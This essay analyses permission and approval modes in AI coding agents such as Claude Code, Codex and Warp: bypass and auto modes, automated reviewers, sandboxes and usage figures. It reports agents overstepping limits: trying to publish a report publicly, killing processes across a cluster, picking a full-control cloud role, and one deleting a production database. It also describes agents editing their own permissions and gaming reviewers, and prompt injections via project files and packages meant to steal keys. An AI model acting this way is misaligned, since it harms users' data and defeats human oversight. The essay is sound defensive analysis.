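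Some of these permissions overlap. If a user sets "run commands" to "never" but "control terminal" to "always", the AI could still type out a command by sending keystrokes. Reading is also risky, because with "view contents" at "always", iTerm2 can attach the visible screen to every message, including any password on it.

The menu can also briefly grant more access than the user intends. Each click moves a permission to the next value, from "never" to "ask" to "always" and back to "never", so a user who wants to change "ask" to "never" must pass through "always".

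iTerm2 also has orchestration chats, which can read all of the user's sessions by default but must ask before typing into one. If the user mentions a session by name with an @ sign, the AI may act there without further prompts. iTerm2 posts each such grant in the chat with a Revoke button next to it. This is a good design, because the user can see what they have granted and withdraw it in the same place.

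Warp's permissions have a fourth level, "agent decides", which *Profiles & Permissions* defines as the agent acting alone when it is confident and asking when it is uncertain. In the command-line version, this is the default for shell commands, though file edits still prompt every time. Like any check that depends on the model's judgement, it doesn't catch mistakes the agent doesn't suspect.

Warp backs this up with a denylist, which in Warp means commands that need approval, not commands it refuses. The built-in list covers `rm`, `curl` and other risky commands, and it applies even if the user has set shell commands to "always allow". Two details can catch users out:

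- In the command-line version, a user who writes their own denylist replaces the built-in one. Somebody who adds a single command to be safer could lose the protection against all the others.
- Warp gives `find .*` as an example of the read-only commands that users often put on the allowlist. But `find` can also delete the files it finds, and Warp runs anything on the allowlist without asking, unless the denylist also matches it.

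### From one approval to every session

Users can allow an agent to run one more command or to do nearly anything, for a few seconds or indefinitely. These are the main ways to do so in Claude Code.

| What the user does | What it allows | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes" to a prompt | One action | That action only | Nothing left to undo |
| Chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command | Every command that matches the saved rule | All later sessions in the repository | Remove the rule in `/permissions` |
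| Presses Shift+Tab to change mode | Whatever the new mode allows | Until the next change of mode or the end of the session | Press Shift+Tab again |
| Starts with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Nearly everything | That session | Change mode or quit |
| Sets a default mode in their own settings | Whatever that mode allows | Every new session that nothing else overrides | Edit the settings file |

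Undoing a grant only affects what the agent does next. It doesn't reverse a command that has already run.

A saved rule is the easiest of these to forget. The current mode is always visible in the status bar, but saved rules stay off the screen unless the user opens the `/permissions` menu, which lists every rule and the file it comes from. Anthropic says that removing a rule takes effect from the agent's next tool call.

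In Codex, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session (OpenAI, 2026). In Warp, auto-approve lasts for one conversation, and new conversations start with it off unless the user launches the program with `warp --auto-approve`. By default, auto-approve also skips the user's denylist, but a setting can keep the list in force.

Claude Code also lets the user change modes while answering other questions. A prompt about a shell command can include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and sends later ones to the automated reviewer. One of the answers for approving a plan also switches to auto mode, or to bypass mode if the user started the session with bypass enabled. In both cases, a user who is thinking about one command or plan also decides how Claude Code will treat everything after it.

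Bypass mode is harder to turn on. A user can't switch to it in a session that started without it enabled. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in this mode with administrator privileges, except in a sandbox it recognises. The first time, it shows a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does. It saves the user's acceptance in their settings, so the warning doesn't appear again unless they delete that entry. Showing it every time would probably not help much, since people stop reading warnings they see every day.

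Having bypass mode available changes how Claude Code behaves even when the user hasn't switched to it. In plan mode, Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Anthropic says that Claude Code doesn't enforce this block in a terminal session where bypass is available. Claude is still instructed not to edit, but any edit it attempts will go through without a prompt. If both bypass and auto mode are enabled, a user pressing Shift+Tab to reach auto mode also passes through bypass first.

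Even bypass mode keeps a few prompts, such as the one before an `rm` command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the home directory. Users can remove that prompt too by setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` before they start the program.

### Settings that arrive with a project

A team can store an agent's settings in the project's folder so that everyone on the project shares them. This is convenient for a rule that allows `npm test`, but it would be dangerous for a setting that turns off approval, because whoever wrote the file would be putting other people's computers at risk.

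Suppose a stranger's project contains a settings file that turns on bypass mode and a readme with a planted instruction to send the user's keys to a server. A user downloads the project and asks the agent how to install it. If the agent's harness applied the settings file, the agent could send the keys without prompting the user for approval, because the attacker would have supplied both the instruction and the permission to carry it out.

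Claude Code therefore ignores bypass mode in a project's settings files and starts the session in manual mode. Its cloud version ignores the setting in any settings file. Users can still turn on bypass mode with the startup flag or in their personal settings.

Claude Code doesn't accept auto mode from a project's files either. According to Anthropic, it then uses the built-in starting mode instead of the one in the user's personal settings. The built-in mode for terminal sessions is now auto, so a project whose files set auto mode could apparently get it even if the user's own default is manual. But the same documentation also describes sessions that start in manual mode for this reason, so the outcome may depend on the version or the account. Users can check the status bar after opening an unfamiliar project to see which mode is active.

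A project can also start a session in accept-edits mode, which lets the agent edit files and run a few file commands, including `rm`, inside the working folder without asking. This is a much smaller risk, because someone who has just downloaded a project can download it again.

Mistral says that its coding agent, Vibe, loads a project's configuration, skills and agent files only from folders the user has trusted. This check covers more than the permission mode, but it depends on a single decision that the user makes before knowing much about the project.

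The agent could also loosen the settings, since they are stored in files it can edit. Claude Code protects its settings folder, and no allow rule in a settings file can approve edits there in advance. Bypass mode lets these edits through, but other modes send them to the user or the automated reviewer. The reviewer also blocks Claude from starting a second agent in bypass mode, or from sending keystrokes to its own window to change its permissions.

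Warp's command-line version is less strict. Users can ask the agent to change its own permissions, and it will edit the settings file. The user normally sees the edit first, but would not with auto-approve on. Unless Warp protects that file separately, a permission the user granted for one conversation could become permanent.

### What an employer can fix or forbid

An administrator can use Claude Code's managed settings to set the mode that sessions start in and, separately, to forbid auto mode, bypass mode or both. If an administrator forbids auto mode while someone is using it, the session leaves that mode once the new setting arrives.

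Setting a starting mode restricts employees much less than forbidding a mode. Claude Code's startup flag takes precedence over any settings file, so an employee whose company starts everyone in manual mode can still launch in auto or bypass mode, or press Shift+Tab later to switch to auto. The special configuration for organisations under HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, also starts sessions in manual mode unless someone has chosen another, but leaves auto and bypass mode available. An employer that wants a person to approve every shell command has to forbid both.

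OpenAI applies such a prohibition to its own staff. Its managed requirements permit only the read-only and workspace-write sandbox levels, so employees can't choose full access. OpenAI can also vary the requirements by team, which lets it test a looser policy on a few people first.

In Warp, an organisation's administrators can fix each setting or leave it to the employee. According to Warp, fixed settings appear greyed out, while those marked "Respect User Setting" are left to the employee. A team's denylist also applies during auto-approve, when Warp ignores the user's own denylist by default.

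Employers can use the same powers to loosen controls. Garner Health, a health care company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through managed settings, according to Anthropic. One advantage was that the company no longer depended on hand-maintained lists of allowed commands. Managed settings apply only to the product that reads them, so an employee who finds them too strict may install a different agent, unless the company controls that as well.

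### How far users loosen the controls

The fullest usage figures come from Anthropic's announcement of 7 August 2026, a week before the company began making auto mode the default. The figures count different things, so they need careful reading.

| What Anthropic measured | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Has written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active terminal users, June 2026 |
| Has a rule that allows an interpreter, such as Python | 43% | Active terminal users, June 2026 |
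| Has a rule that allows every shell command | 5% | Active terminal users, June 2026 |
| Has used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Starts in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

The two kinds of broad rule, at 43% and 5%, add up to 48%. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a broad one, not just narrow ones like `npm test`. Anthropic's sentence could also mean that they are shares of the people with rules. In that case, about 24% of active users would have a broad rule, which is still a lot. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

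The 62% is hard to interpret because it includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` and people who work in bypass mode every day.

The 25% is clearer, and it shows that a flag with "dangerously" in its name doesn't deter many people. But it counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions will also have run in containers or virtual machines, where Anthropic recommends bypass mode, but the figures don't show how many.

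The 25% is also a rough baseline for the damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 28% of which involved automatic approval. If a quarter of all sessions run in bypass mode, 28% is about the share we would expect if the mode did not make damage more likely. However, the reports cover thirteen products and mostly an earlier period, and they include every kind of automatic approval. People who run bypass mode in a container also have less to lose, and so less damage to report. The comparison is too rough to show that bypass mode is safe, but it weakens the case that these reports alone show it to be dangerous.

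### Trust or escape

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic calls a form of active monitoring. Checking an agent less often is reasonable if it fails less often, and Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

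The other reading is that people turn off the prompts because they are sick of them. Parts of Anthropic's own announcement support this, such as the statement that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. The broad rules suggest this too. A user who trusts an agent to run the tests can allow only the tests, so a rule allowing all of Python mostly shows that the user wants the prompts to stop.

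The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it looks. In manual mode, a user can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Without prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop it, so interruptions should go up even if users pay no more attention. Users may well step in less often overall. In figures Anthropic published in March, users refused about 7% of prompts. At that rate, a user who sees two prompts in a turn will refuse at least one in about 14% of turns, which is more than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt. Unlike a refusal, an interruption often comes after the command runs.

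Many interruptions are corrections or technical details and have little to do with danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. This isn't alarming in itself, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and most need no correction. But people may or may not have been watching much of that work.

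The study also can't show that experience causes the change. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such people may have been keener on automation from the start. Anthropic reports automatic approval and interruptions separately, so it is unclear whether the people who use automatic approval also interrupt more. Comparing the same users' interruption rates with and without automatic approval would largely settle this.

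Both readings are probably true of different people, and even of one person on different days, but the evidence for escape seems somewhat stronger, especially for the broad rules. People acting on informed trust should supervise more closely where more can go wrong. On Anthropic's platform for developers, though, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks aren't always riskier, and approving every step of a long job is impractical, as Anthropic says. Still, people seem to supervise less partly because a job has too many steps to check, which isn't evidence that the steps are safe.

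## Which permissions an agent should start with

Some users never change a product's starting setting, so the vendor has in effect chosen for them. Others find the setting so annoying that they change it. If they mainly want to escape prompts, they may go straight to bypass mode when a slightly looser setting would have satisfied them.

Many users seem to keep an agent's default permissions, and many others seem to switch to looser ones. When Claude Code still started everyone in manual mode, 38% of users had never used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some of them were probably new, and some may have liked the prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how many people would keep whatever default they were given. Zhong and colleagues write that users who turn on YOLO mode accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. A vendor therefore has to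 weigh how well a default protects the people who keep it against how many people it drives to looser permissions.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges they need for the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error.

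To fix a failing test, a coding agent needs to read and edit the project and run the tests. It doesn't need the user's SSH key, but it can read that key if it starts with all the user's rights. The next task may be to publish the program, which does require a key, so any fixed set of privileges will be too broad for one task or too narrow for the other. Claude Code partly addresses this problem for network access when its sandbox and auto mode are both on. According to Anthropic, the model lists the servers that a command needs, the automated reviewer evaluates them together with the command, and an approval allows access to those servers for that command only.

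The principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a system should refuse access by default and list the conditions for granting it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people soon notice a forgotten permission, because the system refuses something it should allow, whereas a forgotten prohibition may leave a gap for years because everything appears to work.

Claude Code follows this principle in some places. It shows a prompt in the terminal before running a command that it recognises as deleting the home directory, even in auto mode and bypass mode, and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. A script that starts Claude Code without choosing a permission mode gets manual mode, so calls that need approval fail unless the script's author has arranged for approval. But if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

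On their own, the two principles favour starting an agent with very little access. But Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy to use, so that people routinely apply it correctly. Ease of use matters even more for agents, because the person the default protects can usually turn it off with one flag.

### Five products' defaults

The table is based on Zhong and colleagues' comparison of file access. The rows for Claude Code and Codex use newer documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI, while the other three rows come from the 2026 paper and may be out of date.

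| | Edits in the project | Shell commands | Network | Sandbox | Who answers approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Allowed | Reviewer judges most | Reviewer judges requests | Off | A second model |
| Codex | Allowed | Run in the sandbox | Off unless the user approves | On | The user |
| Gemini CLI | User decides | 75 built-in rules, then the user | No separate limit | Off | The user |
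| Cursor | Allowed | Run in the sandbox | User decides | On | The user |
| Copilot in VS Code | User decides | 122 built-in rules, then the user | No separate limit | Off | The user |

Zhong and colleagues didn't compare network access. "No separate limit" is inferred from the lack of a sandbox, because without one an approved command has the same network access as any other program the user starts. Cursor's entry is based on Haugland's account of its sandbox.

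The defaults for editing files outside the project differ more than the table suggests. Gemini CLI and Copilot blocked their built-in tools from making these edits, and Codex asked the user. Cursor allowed them, although it confined its shell commands to a sandbox. A Cursor user who relied on the sandbox might not have realised that the editing tool could change files outside it.

The table gives Codex's default for folders under version control, though Codex may start in read-only until the user says they trust the folder. In newer documentation, OpenAI still recommends asking the user for approval in most tasks. In the desktop app, Auto-review and full access each appear in the permissions menu only after the user turns that option on in the app's settings. The user then has to select it from the menu, so a single careless click is less likely to remove the prompts.

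### How Claude Code moved from manual to auto mode

Claude Code still asked before editing a file when Zhong and colleagues made their comparison. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud, kept manual mode at first so that administrators could review the change.

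From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the next week for the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode became the default for their organisations.

Some sessions still start in manual mode:

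- Organisations with the special configuration for medical privacy start there unless someone chooses another mode.
- Scripted runs that don't set a mode start there from version 2.1.302.
- Claude Code falls back to manual mode if the chosen model is too old for auto mode, or if an administrator or Anthropic has turned auto mode off.
- Users keep manual mode if they had already set it as their default.

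The last exception doesn't cover people who preferred manual mode but never set it in a settings file because it was already the default. Claude Code starts them in auto mode, just as it does people who had never thought about permissions, and shows a notice at the top of the first session. It may ask people who had set another default, once, whether they want to switch to auto mode.

Anthropic also stopped charging individual and Team subscribers for the reviewer's work, which removed a reason to avoid it. The company has a commercial interest in the change as well as a safety argument, because it sells models built for long tasks and says auto mode makes them more practical to leave running for hours.

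### Asking before every action

An approval prompt shows the command to the person most likely to know what matters. The user may know that a colleague still needs a branch, or that a database with "test" in its name is the real one, even if nobody has written this down where an agent could read it. Asking first also lets new users learn what an agent does before they trust it. If the prompts are excessive, the user finds out quickly and loses only some time.

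Manual mode depends on users reading the prompts, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. Users who find the prompts annoying also tend to add broad allow rules or turn the prompts off. Their protection may then be much weaker than the default the vendor describes.

People in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught far more when they saw better information, so supporters could reply that the prompts are at fault. That finding is a good reason to improve prompts, but it supports a product that asks rarely and explains well rather than one that prints a line of shell code every few minutes.

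### Letting the agent act freely in a sandbox

A sandbox works even if the user isn't paying attention or an attacker has fooled the model. Willison worries about a prompt injection in which a third-party package contains instructions to run `uvx fetch-model-files .` before the tests, supposedly to download some files. The command actually downloads and runs a second malicious package, which steals data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against this.

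A sandbox could limit what a malicious command steals, but only if the user doesn't grant the command too much access. The command needs the network, so the user would be asked to approve what looks like an ordinary download. The thief would get little if the user allowed a connection to only one server and the command couldn't read the user's keys, but if the user let the whole command run outside the sandbox, the thief could take anything the user can read.

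The more common problem is damage to the project itself, which the agent must be able to edit even in a sandbox. Letting the agent act freely in a sandbox is therefore a good default only when the project has a backup.

Users also have a reason to turn the sandbox off when it blocks their builds. OpenAI advises users who get too many approval requests to adjust what the sandbox allows first, for example by making a specific folder writable. This is sensible, though each change gives later tasks access they may not need.

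### Having a second model review actions

An automated reviewer can judge effects that a sandbox can't, such as what a permitted request will do on somebody else's server. Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that auto mode stopped while its own staff were using it. When uploading a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. When a user asked for read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

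The last case shows the advantage most clearly. Requests for the billing role and the administrator's role might go to the same server with the same credentials, so only a check that compares the request with the task would tell them apart. But Anthropic picked these examples because the reviewer succeeded, so they don't show how often it does.

Users may find it harder to notice when an automated reviewer stops working than when they become careless themselves. Someone who approves commands without reading them can realise it, but a user sees the same thing whether the reviewer lets through a good command or a bad one. Millions of people may also rely on the same reviewer, so an attack that gets past it once could work against many of them, whereas people make their mistakes more independently. OpenAI says it monitors for attempts by Codex to game Auto-review, so it considers the agent itself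 a possible source of such attacks.

A reviewer can be used together with a sandbox. OpenAI gives its own staff both, with a network policy that allows expected servers, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Customers of Codex and Claude Code get one of the two by default and have to turn on the other. The default is the sandbox in Codex and the reviewer in Claude Code.

### Harm in flagged sessions

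Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, 0 meant a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant an irreversible disaster for the whole company.

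Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

These percentages cover only the sessions the pipeline flagged, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each group caused serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the modes were equally safe. If it flagged auto sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it looks. Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged each kind.

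Users had also chosen their own mode. People who worked on production systems may have stayed in manual mode because their work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. On the other hand, auto sessions may have been longer, with more chances for something to go wrong.

The grading could also favour auto mode. The reviewer's typical mistake is to treat a vague request as consent, and a grading model that made the same mistake would leave out the harm that the reviewer had missed. Anthropic doesn't say which model did the grading or whether people checked the results.

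It also doesn't report the number of sessions. With 100 in each group, the difference would be about six sessions against two, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, it would be 63 against 24, which is unlikely to be chance. The comparison is weak evidence for auto mode, though it agrees with the experiment with testers. A much better test would assign new users a starting mode at random and count the harm in all their sessions.

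### How much bypass mode matters

Anthropic's comparison also leaves out sessions in bypass mode, which have no reviewer of either kind. A simple model can include them. Let *b* be the share of sessions in bypass mode, and let *m* be the miss rate of whatever check the other sessions use. The share of dangerous commands that run is then

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*.

About 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode before the change. The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer missed 11%.

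| Check outside bypass mode | Sessions in bypass mode | Miss rate | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like the testers | 25% | 86.4% | 90% |
| Automated reviewer | 25% | 11% | 33% |
| People like the testers | 0% | 86.4% | 86% |
| Automated reviewer | 0% | 11% | 11% |

The share of sessions run in bypass mode hardly matters when inattentive people are the check, but it matters a lot with the reviewer, because bypass sessions then account for 25 of the 33 percentage points. Halving the reviewer's miss rate would lower the total from 33% to 29%, while halving the use of bypass mode would lower it to 22%. A default that gets people out of bypass mode could therefore help more than a better reviewer.

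The model assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session, that nothing stops them in bypass mode, and that each one in the other kind of session goes through a single check. It leaves out standing rules, undo and sandboxes, including the containers in which some people use bypass mode. The miss rates come from one experiment with artificial commands, so the totals are only illustrative.

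If the same share of people used bypass mode under either default, human review would work better whenever people missed fewer than 11% of the dangerous commands. Few people are likely to be that accurate all day, but the threshold depends on the commands. On the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues tested, auto mode's reviewer missed about 70%, so a user would do better by catching a little over 30%. Someone who knows which branches are theirs could well do that.

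The comparison changes if manual prompts drive people to bypass mode. With 25% of sessions in bypass mode, manual mode would let through at least 25% of the dangerous commands even if everyone else judged every command correctly. Auto mode would let through fewer once its own share of bypass sessions fell below about 16%. The share under the new default would be important evidence of whether the change was right, but Anthropic's announcement could not include it because the announcement came out a week before the change.

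### Defaults that depend on the job

Averages like these combine very different jobs. An agent tidying a hobby project in a container shouldn't start with the same permissions as an agent with credentials for a hospital's database, so a vendor could vary the default with the stakes, the environment and the user.

Vendors already do some of this. Codex checks for version control, and Claude Code starts medical organisations in manual mode. Auto mode is also stricter about riskier actions, allowing most edits in the project but blocking production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage by default. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

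Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who makes a similar distinction himself. He uses auto mode for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions open at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's proposed change for him, he switches to manual approval because the result affects another team.

The harness can't always make that distinction for the user. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the production database. A check of the folder or task at the start of the session would probably have rated the job low-risk. Version control is an imperfect signal too, since a folder under Git can hold a day's uncommitted work.

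A product could start beginners in manual mode and loosen permissions as they gain experience, but the number of prompts they have approved may be a poor measure of experience. Anthropic's testers got worse at spotting danger as they answered more prompts, so a product that counted approvals might remove its checks just as users stopped reading the prompts.

A default with many exceptions is also hard to remember. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be simple and to match the user's understanding of what they do. Someone who uses Claude Code at home, at work and in scripts may now get a different mode in each. Adjustments to the default are easiest to defend when they depend on something the harness can reliably check and display, such as whether the folder is under version control or whether anyone is there to answer a prompt.

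### What users gain and lose when prompts disappear

The most obvious benefit is saved time. Nuro, a company that uses auto mode, has agents work on research overnight and reviews the results in the morning, which would not be possible if someone had to approve each command. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of Auto-review's denials, so users often don't have to step in even when an action is blocked.

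Anthropic adds that among companies on its Team and Enterprise plans, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison. Teams that adopted auto mode early may have been more productive already, and a pull request can be large or trivial, so the figure is weak evidence of how much more work gets done.

Without approval prompts, users can still decide what the agent should do, set rules beforehand and examine the finished work. They may exercise this control better, because these decisions are fewer and easier to understand than a hundred shell commands. A user who approved every command without reading it loses very little when the prompts go away.

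A careful user gives up more when an automated reviewer replaces permission prompts. Prompts let the user refuse actions that are harmless but unwanted, such as a clumsy way of solving the problem. An automated reviewer checks for danger and will usually allow these actions, so the user has to notice them later and ask the agent to redo the work. The user also sees less of how the agent works and will probably get fewer clarifying questions.

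Auto mode shifts some control from the user to Anthropic. In manual mode, users decide for themselves what is too risky, while auto mode applies Anthropic's rules unless somebody changes them. Users can print the full list of rules with `claude auto-mode defaults` and add exceptions, but a few prohibitions stay in force until they leave the mode. According to Anthropic, when the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives only the name of the rule in most sessions, such as "Data Exfiltration", so a user who disagrees may have to work out what the reviewer objected to.

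Users who want all the prompts back can return to manual mode. They can instead set ask rules for the few commands they care about, so that they get a handful of prompts they have a reason to read, but they have to know in advance which commands those are.
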